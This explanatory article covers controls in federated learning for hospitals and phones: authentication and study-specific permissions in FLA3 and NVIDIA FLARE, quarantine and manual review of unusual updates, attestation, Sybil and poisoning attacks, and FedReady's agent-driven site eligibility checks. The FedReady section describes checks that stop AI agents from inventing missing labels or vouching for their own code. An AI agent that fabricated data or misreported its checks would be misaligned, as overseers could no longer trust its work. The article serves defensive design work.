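# Participation controls, manual review and quarantine in collaborative machine learning

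## How collaborative training works and where rules can intervene

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the organisations or devices that hold them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is a proposed change to the model. A server, the coordinator, combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. The clients and coordinator together make up a federation. The name and the standard algorithm come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google, whose paper *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* proposed learning from the photos and typed text on people's phones without copying either to a data centre. Hospitals took up the method because privacy law makes patient records hard to pool and because, as the European Union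 (2025) points out in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a single hospital may have too few patients with a given disease to train a useful model alone.

Because each participant keeps its own data, nobody can inspect all the data. A federation therefore needs rules on who may take part, which updates to include, which decisions a person must check and what to record. Each rule applies at a particular point in training.

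### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round of federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the coordinator chooses some or all of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, often going through the data several times in small batches, and returns the result. The coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the model performs well enough.

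With K clients taking part, the average is

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

where w₁ is the model that client 1 returns, n₁ is the number of training examples client 1 holds, and n is the total across all K clients. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and the coordinator applies the formula to each of them separately. Clients can send whole models or only the differences from the old one. The result is the same, since the weights add up to one.

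Take an invented consortium of three hospitals that trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with a university running the coordinator. Ashby has 6,000 labelled X-rays, Brook has 3,000 and Carrow has 1,000, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose one parameter currently stands at 0.50, and after local training Ashby returns 0.60, Brook 0.40 and Carrow 1.00. The new shared value is

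0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.58

Carrow proposed a change five times as large as Ashby's, but it moves the shared value slightly less (by 0.05 against 0.06) because Carrow has a sixth as much data as Ashby. An unweighted average would have given 0.67.

The weights are accurate only if the reported counts are. If Carrow reported 10,000 X-rays instead of 1,000, the same three updates would produce 0.78, and the university has no way of counting the X-rays itself. Weighting by sample size is common. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2024), in *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare*, reviewed 89 papers that proposed new federated methods for health data. Of the 50 that discussed how to weight the clients, 38 used sample size.

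Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged the two. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. A hospital that trains from an outdated model by mistake may therefore harm the average even if its data are good, which is one reason to check which model version each update started from.

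### Federations of institutions and federations of devices

The European Union report distinguishes two kinds of federation by their clients. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are a small number of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, each with a lot of data. In a cross-device federation, they are a large number of devices, such as phones and watches, each holding only the data its own user has generated. McMahan and colleagues expected the phones in a federation to outnumber the training examples on an average phone. They also expected a phone to join only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and for only a few rounds a day.

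This difference determines which rules are practical. Three hospitals can each sign a contract and name a contact person, but a million phone owners cannot, and nobody can examine their updates one by one. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) gives scale as one reason human review is hard to fit into federated learning, since each device might need a person's attention.

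The original phone design also discards information that most controls need. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging updates does not require knowing where they came from, so clients could remove identifying details and send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. They also saw no reason to keep an update once the server had applied it. Both choices protect phone users, but a coordinator that cannot tell who sent an update cannot check the sender's permission or suspend the sender, and investigators cannot examine an update that has been deleted. Federations of institutions usually have to give up some of that anonymity.

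### Honest differences and corrupted updates

Data are heterogeneous, or non-IID, when they differ in kind or distribution from client to client. If all the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's expected average error would equal the federation's. Real clients' data are not assigned this way. Zhang and colleagues note that hospitals serve different patient populations and follow different clinical practices, so both the share of sick patients and the way staff record them can vary. Suppose Carrow is a specialist chest clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, compared with one in twenty at Ashby. Carrow's update will pull the model strongly toward fitting its own patients, even though nothing is wrong with the update.

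Poisoning corrupts the shared model through manipulated data or updates. Someone at Carrow could relabel pneumonia X-rays as healthy before training, or edit the numbers in the update. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also describe free riders, clients that contribute none of their data but still receive the finished model. A free rider might send the model back almost unchanged.

An honest chest clinic and a saboteur can send the same 1.00, so the coordinator can't tell them apart by that value alone. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues add that poisoning can do particularly severe damage when clients' data differ, so the federations with the most honest variation are also those that an attack could harm most. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing each client's update with the others and investigating any that differ greatly. They report that none of the 89 papers did this, although three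 compared models between clients to group similar ones together.

### What each party can see

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) is a framework for proving cryptographically that participants followed agreed rules. Its premise is that no party sees the whole process. The coordinator cannot judge the quality of the training data because it has no access to them, and the hospitals cannot watch the coordinator combine their updates.

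The second gap gets less attention than the first. Suppose that, in the example, the university applies equal weights by mistake and sends out 0.67 instead of 0.58. Ashby knows that it sent 0.60 and got 0.67 back, but it doesn't know what Brook and Carrow sent, so it cannot tell that 0.67 is wrong. George and colleagues list other things a dishonest server could do, such as replaying old messages or counting one contribution twice.

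The three hospitals could catch the error by showing one another their updates and counts, but an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. Some federations instead use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates even from the coordinator. The university would then see only the combined result and could not tell that Carrow's 1.00 was unusual.

George and colleagues define a policy as an agreed rule on what a client or an aggregator does. It must state the conditions for compliance precisely enough for someone to check them. They do not consider why a participant broke a policy, so a compromised, faulty or negligent hospital counts the same as a malicious one. This is sensible because the coordinator usually cannot tell these cases apart.

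### The same round with controls in place

Suppose the consortium has reached its twelfth round. Before sending out the model, the coordinator runs the **admission** check to verify that the participant is really Brook and that Brook has permission to train in this study today. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethics approval that expires halfway through a study. If permission is checked only when a hospital joins, and not during training, the hospital keeps contributing unnoticed after the approval expires, and the breach can invalidate the whole study's results.

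The next step is local training, where the federation has the least control because only the hospital sees what happens. The federation can test beforehand whether the hospital's data suit the task, and it can demand evidence about the training afterwards.

When the updates arrive, the coordinator checks each one before using it. The update must come from an admitted hospital, belong to this round, start from the current model and have an overall size within the agreed limit. Carrow's update passes all of these checks, but it could still be harmful because, as George and colleagues note, a harmful update can stay within a size limit.

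Next the coordinator sets the weights. Carrow's updates have differed from the others for several rounds, so the consortium could down-weight Carrow, say by counting its 1,000 X-rays as 500, which brings the new value to 0.56. Or it could **quarantine** Carrow by temporarily setting its weight to zero. Ashby and Brook would then have weights of two-thirds and one-third, and the new value would be 0.53. Quarantine protects the model if Carrow is a saboteur, but if Carrow is an honest chest clinic, it excludes the hospital with the highest share of pneumonia cases from training.

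Software that compares numbers cannot settle which it is, so the consortium's rules require **manual review** before a quarantine can run beyond three rounds. A named data manager calls Carrow, asks about its patients and looks at how staff there label the X-rays. This may take days, while a round takes an hour, so the consortium has to decide in advance whether to pause training or continue without Carrow.

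The coordinator **logs** each round, recording which hospitals it admitted, the counts they reported, the outcome of every check, the weights it used, the reviewer's name and the resulting model version. Keeping old versions lets a federation that later discovers a bad update return to the model from before that update. Zhang and colleagues found no discussion of version control for the shared model in any of their 89 papers.

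### Who sets the rules

Participants set the conditions for joining a federation in an agreement that they conclude before training starts. In *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026) stress that these conditions come from the agreement and not from what the software supports. They add that the common open-source frameworks usually leave participation rules to the organisations that use them. A consortium that installs such a framework without writing its own rules may have very few rules on participation.

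*Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations*, a guide from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists what an agreement should cover. The list includes procedures for admission, suspension and exit, and minimum expectations for data quality, data format and contribution. It also includes access to the model and logs, each member's security duties, incident response, and the treatment of low-quality, stale or minimal updates.

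Some of these topics are easier than others to turn into checkable rules. A program can test a minimum contribution, such as "at least 500 labelled X-rays and eight rounds out of every ten", if it has a reliable count. "Adequate data quality" needs either a measurable definition or a person to judge it. A hospital that leaves can stop sending updates at once, but its earlier updates are already part of the shared model, so the agreement has to specify whether they may stay there.

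GovTech also names the decisions that need formal sign-off, including admitting a participant, choosing the privacy controls, releasing the model and accepting any remaining risk. These decisions are occasional, so a committee can handle them. The guide leaves round-by-round choices, such as whether Carrow counts today, to whatever procedure the members write.

Ethics committees and regulators also impose conditions, so the members cannot write whatever rules they like. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, under health-data law, training after an approval has expired is unauthorised processing of personal data, even if no record leaves the hospital. George and colleagues expect the EU AI Act to require many medical AI systems to have automatic logging and protection against poisoning, with the duties for regulated products such as medical devices starting on 2 August 2028.

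People who have run a real federation tend to put this organisational work first. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, a commentary from the team behind one such project, argues that success depended far more on governance and trust-building than on sophisticated algorithms. The project linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries between 2022 and 2025. This is one project's experience, but the team had little reason to play down its own technical work.

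### How often published work includes such controls

Federated learning methods in health care rarely include node authentication, a check that a message really comes from an approved participant. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that 87 of 89 methods lacked it. That figure comes from a June 2024 review by several of the same authors, which covered papers from January 2015 to February 2023. The review found two papers that made sure a client belonged to the approved network before accepting its data. The 87 are all the remaining papers, so a paper that never mentioned authentication counts as lacking it. The count may also reflect the fact that 83 of the 89 papers used software their authors had written themselves, whereas Flower, an established platform, includes node authentication.

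The second figure comes from a 2025 scoping review by Rebekah Eden and co-authors, which found that only 7 of 39 reviewed papers examined governance mechanisms for federated learning. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025), a statement from the lead author's institution, explains that the team deliberately included related techniques and that most of the 39 studies dealt with traditional machine learning. The figure therefore shows how little of the governance literature concerned federated learning, not what share of federated projects had governance rules.

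Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, found that 16 of 38 studies from 2020 to 2024 discussed governance mechanisms. This share is much higher than 7 of 39, but the two numbers do not show a trend because they selected only studies that discussed ethics.

Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, classed only 25 of 772 papers, or 3.2%, as real-world deployments. A simulated federation has no outsiders to turn away and no ethics approval that can lapse, which probably explains much of the missing authentication. It also means that most published methods have never been used in the situations these controls are for.

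## Rules on who may join: identity, permission and expiry

When the university's server gets a message that appears to come from Brook's computer, it has to check both identity and permission. Authentication establishes whether the computer really belongs to Brook. Authorisation establishes whether Brook may do what the message requests, in this study, at this time. Brook can pass authentication and still lack authorisation, for example because its ethics approval has expired, or because it is asking to train in a stroke study when it only has permission for the pneumonia study on the same server.

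Federations of institutions usually authenticate with certificates. A certificate is a file, signed by an authority that the members trust, that links a name to a public key. An institution proves that a certificate is its own by using the matching private key, which nobody else should have. In mutual TLS, a version of the protocol that secures websites, the client and the server check each other's certificates before they exchange anything else.

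This proof depends on how people handle the private keys. NVIDIA's *Identity Security*, part of the documentation for its federated learning software FLARE, describes a setup in which a project administrator generates everyone's private keys and sends them out in password-protected packages. NVIDIA advises sending the passwords separately and acknowledges that the security of this setup depends on trusting the people involved. An administrator who generated Brook's key could pose as Brook. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes an alternative in which each participant generates and keeps its own private key, and the administrator only approves the certificate.

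### How FLA3 makes and enforces decisions

FLA3 is a platform that Zhang and colleagues built for BloodCounts!, an international consortium that studies full blood counts, a routine test of the cells in a patient's blood. The name stands for federated learning with authentication, authorisation and accounting, where accounting means recording who did what. The team built it on Flower and kept Flower's authentication. They then compared data-protection and research rules in the United States, Europe, India and West Africa, and derived five requirements that the rules had in common:

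1. Every participant must prove which institution it is. Regulators and ethics committees approve institutions for research, so FLA3 identifies institutions and leaves each one to control its own staff.
2. Permission covers one study only, because ethics committees approve one research protocol at a time.
3. Each institution has a role. A participant contributes updates, while an observer only receives results and may test the model.
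4. Permission ends automatically when the ethics approval, the protocol or the data-sharing agreement ends.
5. The system records every action that matters for security.

FLA3 is meant to stop an attacker that is already a member. The attacker has a valid certificate and can connect to the server, but it may lack approval for a particular request. It could be a hospital that keeps training after its approval has expired, or an observer that submits updates. It could also leave information out of a request, hoping the server will accept the incomplete request.

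FLA3 separates access decisions from their enforcement. A single program next to the coordinator, the policy decision point, holds the rules and checks each request against them. The rules are in XACML, a standard language for access policies. The parts of the server that carry out sensitive actions, called policy enforcement points, must request a decision before acting and follow it. A consortium can therefore change a rule without rewriting the training software, but the rules have no effect on an action if the part of the server that carries it out doesn't request a decision.

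The server checks permission when a hospital's computer registers, when it starts the training program for a study, and in every round before aggregation. The check in every round catches permissions that expire during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier real-world federations, including the drug-discovery project MELLODDY, relied on agreements between organisations. Even if an agreement forbids it, a hospital's computer can keep training after the hospital's approval ends if its credentials still work.

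### Working through the formula

FLA3 represents a request as r = (n, a, σ, τ), where n is the hospital, a is the action (train or evaluate), σ is the study and τ is the time of the request. Evaluating means testing the model on the hospital's own data without proposing a change to the model. The request must meet three conditions, which the paper calls predicates.

The study must still be valid:

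V_σ(σ, τ) := τ < expiry(σ)

The hospital must be a member of that study, and its membership must not have expired:

V_m(n, σ, τ) := n ∈ members(σ) and τ < expiry_m(n, σ)

The hospital's role must allow the action:

V_r(n, a) := role(n) = participant, if a = train

V_r(n, a) := role(n) = participant or observer, if a = evaluate

FLA3 grants the request only if all three hold:

Auth(r) := V_σ(σ, τ) and V_m(n, σ, τ) and V_r(n, a)

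Suppose the pneumonia study has approval until the end of December, but Brook's own ethics approval runs out at noon today, between rounds 12 and 13. A fourth hospital, Dale, has joined as an observer. And someone at the university has re-entered Carrow's membership record and left the expiry date blank. The decision point would then give these answers:

| Request | Study valid | Membership valid | Role allows it | Decision |
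|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook trains at 11:30 (round 12) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Brook trains at 12:30 (round 13) | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Dale trains | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Dale evaluates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Carrow trains | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Deny |

Brook's approval expired between 11:30 and 12:30. Its certificate still works, but Brook can no longer take part, and nobody at the university had to notice the expiry or remove Brook by hand. If Brook renews its approval, the university enters the new date and Brook can take part in the next round.

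The refusal also affects the model. Suppose Carrow's record is complete again and the hospitals propose the same values as before: 0.60 from Ashby, 0.40 from Brook and 1.00 from Carrow. The new shared value is 0.58 with Brook included. Without Brook, Ashby has six-sevenths of the weight and Carrow one-seventh, so the value rises to 0.66. Carrow, whose updates were already unusual, has gained influence because of an administrative deadline at Brook.

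A check just before aggregation may come too late, because training after approval has expired is itself a breach. The check keeps Brook's update out of the model, but Brook may already have trained on patient records for half an hour. To prevent that, the server has to check before it sends out the model. FLA3 checks when a hospital starts the training program for a study, so the protection depends on whether the program restarts each round.

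Carrow's request shows what fail-closed means. The decision point refuses it because it can't determine whether Carrow's membership has expired. If the system instead allowed requests when it couldn't evaluate a rule, anyone could get around the rule by leaving out inconvenient information. The drawback of failing closed is that an honest hospital can miss a round because of a clerical error. If the decision program stops responding, nobody can train, which is usually acceptable for a research model because training can wait until someone fixes the fault.

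The formula's third condition has a gap. Zhang and colleagues explain that a hospital may be a participant in one study and an observer in another, but role(n) depends only on the hospital. If Dale were a participant in the stroke study and an observer in the pneumonia study, the formula would allow it only one role, and "participant" would let it train in both. Writing role(n, σ) would fix this. The gap may be only a slip in the notation, but a system built from the formula would need the correction.

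### What the tests of FLA3 measured

The team tested the rules with 47 artificial requests, and all of them produced the expected decision. Of these, 28 covered ordinary decisions: 5 on study approval, 6 on membership, 9 on training, 7 on evaluation and 1 edge case. The other 19 tried to get around the rules. Six left out information, three contained malformed data and three repeated an attribute. The rest included requests timed close to an expiry and an attempt to inject extra attributes.

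XACML allows four answers: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. Malformed requests correctly got "indeterminate", so a server enforcing the rules must refuse any request that doesn't get "permit".

These results show that the decision program applies the written rules consistently, including in awkward cases, but not that the rules are right. The same team wrote the policies, the test generator and the expected answers, and had developed the decision program in earlier work, so a misreading of an ethics rule could appear in both the policy and the expected answer, and the test would pass. The tests also sent requests directly to the decision program, so they can't show that the server always queries it or enforces its decisions.

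Zhang and colleagues also installed the platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. This tested whether the software can run inside real hospital networks. Many of these networks block incoming connections, so FLA3 has the hospital's computer start every exchange with the server. In March 2026, live training across the sites still needed approvals, so the installation couldn't show what happens when a hospital loses permission during a real training run.

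To measure the trained models' performance, the team simulated a federation with data from INTERVAL, a trial of blood donors in England. The data comprised 54,446 samples from 35,315 people at 25 donation centres. The task was to detect iron deficiency from a full blood count. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

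When each centre trained alone, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.845. Federated training raised it to 0.872, the same score as a model trained on the pooled data. The average gain was 0.027, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.036, and 24 of the 25 centres improved. The one that got slightly worse had scored highest when training alone, at 0.898. Centres that had done badly alone tended to gain the most.

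The paper concludes from this that enforcing governance does not degrade predictive performance. The simulation is a weak test of that claim, because all 25 centres trained and the paper reports no refusals. If a check admits everybody, the same centres train on the same data as they would without it, so the check cannot make the model worse. The gain from 0.845 to 0.872 shows the benefit of training together and isn't evidence about whether the rules reduce performance.

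The simulation gives a rough estimate of the loss to an excluded centre, which would have to train alone and would lose the 0.027 on average. It doesn't measure the loss to the other centres. That probably depends on which centre leaves, because a large centre, or one with unusual patients, may be hard to replace. Measuring it would need a different experiment, in which some centres' permissions expire partway through and the results for the remaining centres are compared with an uninterrupted run.

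### Central decisions and local decisions

In FLA3, a single decision point makes authorisation decisions for the whole federation. FLARE used to take a similar approach, in which the server enforced a central policy. According to NVIDIA's *Federated Authorization*, since version 2.2.1 each organisation has written its own policy and enforced it on its own computers. NVIDIA also states that the central server cannot override a site's decision.

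Unlike FLA3's formula, which concerns institutions, FLARE's site policies mostly concern people. A researcher submits a job, a package of training instructions, and the hospital decides whether that researcher may run it on its machines. If a researcher at the university writes a job that includes custom code for cropping X-rays, that code could be a problem for Ashby because it will run next to patient records.

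FLARE checks the researcher's permissions twice. When the researcher submits the job, only the server checks whether they may submit jobs. When the server later schedules the job to run, Ashby and every other site involved check this again under their own policies, and also check whether the researcher may include custom code. Ashby could copy a rule from NVIDIA's sample policy that lets any lead researcher submit jobs but lets only the site's own researchers include custom code. Ashby would then reject the university's job, even though the server had accepted it.

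NVIDIA gives three reasons for not consulting the sites when a job is submitted: this would complicate the system, some sites might be offline, and a job meant for all available sites has no fixed list of sites until it runs. The second check also picks up any policy changes that take effect while the job waits. But a job may run for many rounds after that check, whereas FLA3 repeats its check in each round.

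A central decision about who may join protects the study from a hospital that shouldn't be in it. If Brook hasn't noticed that its approval has expired, a policy that Brook maintains will probably contain the same mistake. Local decisions let each hospital protect itself from everybody else, including a careless or compromised coordinator. Under a purely central system, Ashby would have to trust the university to keep unwelcome code off Ashby's machines.

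A consortium can therefore use both policies and allow an action only if the centre and the site agree. This makes wrongful refusals more common, because a mistake in either policy can block an honest hospital. It also requires someone at each site to maintain the policy. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* explains that FLARE supplies default files, which a site's administrator can replace. A hospital that never looks at them hasn't used its power to set its own rules. Copying the sample policy without reading it wouldn't help much, since the sample lets the project administrator do anything at the site.

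FLARE also fails closed only in some cases. It refuses a command if the site's policy contains no rule for it. But hospitals can add their own checks as plug-ins, and NVIDIA's documentation says that FLARE treats a missing result from a plug-in as approval. If Ashby installed a plug-in to look up ethics approvals, and the plug-in skipped a case by mistake and set no result, the job would go ahead. Similarly, FLARE rejects a job that names an unknown privacy category, but applies no privacy controls if the site has no privacy file. A consortium that requires fail-closed behaviour has to test each check separately, including with the check's configuration file removed.

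### Whether FLARE fixes permission at the start

Zhang and colleagues compare FLA3 with FLARE. They state that FLARE sets authorisation at provisioning, when an administrator creates the certificates and packages for a new federation, and that it cannot enforce participation rules for individual studies during operation or make permissions expire automatically. They cite a 2022 paper on FLARE, and FLARE's current documentation supports only part of their description.

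The part about provisioning applies to older versions. NVIDIA's *Authorization* describes a system in which the administrator configured users' roles during provisioning. Version 2.8.0 added support for several studies on one server, each with its own list of sites. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Study Support*, an administrator can now add sites to a study or remove them without provisioning again or restarting the server. Only a completely new site still needs provisioning, because it needs a certificate.

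The criticism about expiry still seems right. The commands that NVIDIA lists for managing studies can add and remove sites, but none has an option for an end date. If Brook's approval runs out at noon, somebody has to remember to remove Brook. FLARE's certificates expire within 360 days, but their expiry date isn't tied to the ethics approval. If Brook's approval ended 60 days after it received a 360-day certificate, the certificate would keep working for another 300 days.

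| | FLA3 | Current FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One central program | The server and each site |
| Can membership of a study change during operation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a hospital's permission for a study expire by itself? | Yes | No documented end date |
| When does the system check? | At registration, at the start of a study's training program and in every round | At job submission and again at scheduling |

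In FLARE, the certificates of people who administer studies can name up to 64 studies that they may enter. If the project later removes one of these people from the server's list, the certificate still lets them in until it expires, and NVIDIA notes that there is no local list for blocking them sooner. Until then, if their role allows it, they can add other people to the study, and those memberships remain after the certificate expires. Although storing permission in a certificate makes it portable, it also makes it hard to revoke. FLA3 stores permission separately from identity, so changing one entry in its records is enough to revoke it.

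FLARE and FLA3's printed formula share a weakness in how they handle roles. According to FLARE's multi-study guide, a person's role comes from their certificate and is the same in every study, but the release notes for 2.8.0 mention separate role mappings for each study. A consortium that wants someone to lead one study and only observe another should first test whether FLARE allows it.

Permission to join one study doesn't guarantee that a researcher's jobs are kept separate from other studies on the same machine. In FLARE's simplest way of running jobs, a job inherits all the settings of the program that started it, which can include passwords for the hospital's other studies. A researcher correctly authorised for only the pneumonia study could therefore run a job that has the stroke study's database password. Where jobs need isolation, NVIDIA recommends a suitably configured Docker setup,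 which runs each job in its own container.

### Phones, attestation and fake clients

A federation of phones can't rely on contracts or ethics approvals, but it can check remotely whether a client is a genuine device running the expected software. This is called attestation. With hardware attestation, a chip in the device holds a private key that the device's software can't read. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of the running software. The server then checks that the signature comes from a chip of a recognised make and that the fingerprint matches the approved software. The random number stops a device from reusing an old answer.

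A purely software check does something similar without the protected key. It is easier to deploy but weaker, because someone who controls the operating system can alter the checking program. Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest let app developers check whether a request comes from a genuine copy of their app.

FLARE offers hardware attestation for servers, using AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, a client sends an attestation token when it registers, and the server verifies it and replies with its own. This means the client also gets evidence about the server, which ordinary admission checks don't provide. All sites repeat the exchange periodically with new tokens, and the server verifies the clients' tokens again before it deploys a job.

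NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* lists settings in which a token lasts 100 seconds, checks happen every 120 seconds and a failure stops the job. Because each token expires before the next check, a machine can't pass by reusing an old one. Stopping the whole job is a strict response that suits a few well-run servers better than a federation of phones, where devices often drop out.

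Attestation proves which software is running but doesn't verify the data it receives. A genuine keyboard app on a genuine phone will train on whatever the owner types, including deliberate nonsense.

Phone federations are also open to a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many clients that appear to be independent. Suppose a coordinator picks 100 clients at random each round from 10,000 honest phones and averages their updates with equal weight. An attacker who adds one phone gets picked about once in 100 rounds, and then contributes 1% of the average. If the attacker instead registers 2,500 simulated phones, they make up a fifth of the 12,500 clients and supply about 20 of the 100 updates each round.

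Weighting clients by their number of training examples doesn't stop someone from gaining influence through fake clients, because clients report their own numbers. Even with a limit of 500 examples per client, someone with 2,500 clients could claim 1.25 million. Many fake clients can also defeat checks that look for unusual updates, because 20 similar updates can look like they come from a group of users with something in common.

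Institutions are much harder to fake in such numbers. The consortium knows Ashby, Brook and Carrow as legal bodies and issues one certificate to each. On phones, hardware attestation makes the attack more expensive, because each fake client needs a real device. If suitable second-hand phones cost £50 each, 2,500 of them would cost £125,000. This would deter a prankster but perhaps not a company or government with a strong interest in the model.

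Requiring genuine phones makes it more expensive to register many clients only if the coordinator also limits each phone to one client, since a single phone could otherwise register repeatedly. To enforce that limit, the system has to recognise a returning phone, which conflicts with the anonymous design of McMahan and colleagues. Blind signatures partly resolve this conflict. A separate service checks the phone and signs one token for each round without seeing the token. The coordinator can then verify that the token is valid without learning which phone it belongs to. The phones' owners still have to trust the service with a record of who asked for tokens.

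### Mistakes in the rules and harmful updates from members

An access system enforces the rules people write for it, even when those rules contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues wrote FLA3's policies by hand from their reading of the regulations, and they acknowledge that this can introduce errors. They leave formal proofs of policy correctness and tools for detecting conflicts between policies to future work. If someone mistypes the year Brook's approval ends as 2027, FLA3 will permit Brook in every round for an extra year and record each decision as valid.

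A correct rule can also rely on out-of-date information. Suppose an ethics committee suspends Brook's approval in October. The formula compares the time with the recorded expiry date, so Brook keeps its permission until December unless somebody updates the record. Even hourly permission checks achieve little if news of the suspension takes three weeks to arrive. The consortium therefore needs a named person at each hospital who must report such changes within a set time.

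Authorisation covers only who may take part, even when the rules are perfect and the records are up to date. Carrow can have a valid certificate, current approval and the role of participant, and still send an update that damages the model. It may also hold X-rays unsuitable for the task, which is a question of eligibility. Zhang and colleagues state that FLA3 doesn't check the integrity of updates, and they leave malicious updates from approved members to other defences.

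## Whether a site's data fit the task

Suppose a fifth hospital, Elm, applies to train in the pneumonia study. Its certificate is valid, its ethics approval has two years left, and it holds 8,000 chest X-rays in the agreed file format. Each X-ray has a diagnosis code, but Elm's doctors recorded pneumonia and bronchitis under the same code, "acute chest infection". The authorisation rules would let Elm train in every round, but nobody can tell from its records which patients had pneumonia.

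Elm is authorised but not eligible. Eligibility depends on the task as well as the hospital. The same X-rays could help train a model that estimates a patient's age, because Elm records dates of birth. A consortium therefore has to check eligibility again for each new study, even if its members stay the same.

Checking the file format wouldn't reveal Elm's problem. *FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in public data on bowel cancer. In one dataset, a program could calculate a follow-up time from the dates given for all 130 patients. But 93 had no date for the cancer spreading, and no document explained whether a blank meant that it hadn't spread. Keeping only the 37 patients with a date would have selected patients by the outcome under study.

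### How FedReady selects sites

FedReady, an NVIDIA system built on FLARE, selects sites and prepares their data before training starts. For much of this work, it uses AI agents, which are language models that read documents and write code.

The server first describes the task to every site. Each site replies with a summary of its data that leaves out the records and codebooks, and the server keeps every site that might be eligible. This broad search is called discovery. The server then sets a data contract, which specifies what each record must contain and what each field means. FedReady has built-in contracts for some common tasks, and an agent can propose one for a new kind of task.

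At each remaining site, an agent reads the local documentation and writes an adapter, a program that converts the site's records to the contract's format. If the documentation doesn't support the task, the agent declines. Fixed checks run the adapter on up to eight real records and then on the full dataset. They also verify that the labels existed before the agent started, so the agent can't invent missing diagnoses. Another agent writes the training code. The runtime, the conventional software that controls the workflow, tests this code on made-up data and sends any failures back to the agent to fix. Once the sites, data and code are final, the agents stop and ordinary training begins.

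Only the runtime can admit a site, and it ignores an agent's claim that the agent's own code passed. The runtime stores a digest, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, for everything it checks, and rejects any file whose digest has changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these rules control who approves the code but don't guarantee that the code interprets the data correctly.

### Where to decide on exclusion

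The server sees only summaries, while the local checks see the data. Xu and colleagues argue that the server should therefore keep doubtful sites. Let E be the set of eligible sites and S_k the set still under consideration after step k. Recall is the share of eligible sites that remain:

recall after step k = |S_k ∩ E| / |E|

Sites can leave the process but can't come back, so recall can never rise. Suppose Brook's summary doesn't mention pneumonia because Brook uses numeric codes that its codebook explains. If the server drops Brook, the local check won't run there and so can't use the codebook. But the local check can still remove Elm if the server keeps it by mistake.

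The second half of this argument assumes that the later check is sound (it never admits an ineligible site) and complete (it never rejects an eligible one).

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 39 public collections of retinal images, each set up as a separate site on one computer. They gave each site the same four tasks, for a total of 156 decisions. The tasks were to outline the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), outline the cup at its centre, diagnose glaucoma, and draw a box around the disc.

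| Task | Sites kept by the server | Removed by local checks | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the disc | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Outline the cup | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Diagnose glaucoma | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Draw a box around the disc | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 17 | 32 |

In 32 of the 156 cases, the site was eligible for the task. The server kept all 32, so its recall was 1.00. It also kept 17 ineligible cases, so its precision, the share of kept cases that are eligible, was 32/49 = 0.65. The local checks removed all 17 ineligible cases and no eligible ones, which raised precision to 1.00.

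Precision at discovery was lowest for glaucoma, at 10/19 (0.53), because interpreting the diagnosis can require a codebook that the summary omits. One site had documented outlines of eye structures but no codebook for its numeric diagnosis codes, so the local check rejected it for the glaucoma task.

These scores measure agreement with a list of eligible sites that the same team compiled and no independent expert checked. The server received no raw records, but the agents that wrote the adapters used an outside company's models, so extracts from records could reach that company. This posed no privacy problem in the simulation, which used public data, but a real hospital would have to approve the company or run a model on its own machines.

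### When the later check makes mistakes

Suppose the local check wrongly admits one ineligible case in ten. On average, it would admit 1.7 of the 17 ineligible cases left after discovery, or 0.5 if a stricter search had left only five. Keeping doubtful sites therefore risks admitting more ineligible ones, and the consortium has to weigh that risk against the eligible sites that a stricter search would lose. If the check admitted Elm and treated every "acute chest infection" as pneumonia, Elm's 8,000 X-rays would outweigh Ashby's 6,000 and train the model to confuse bronchitis with pneumonia.

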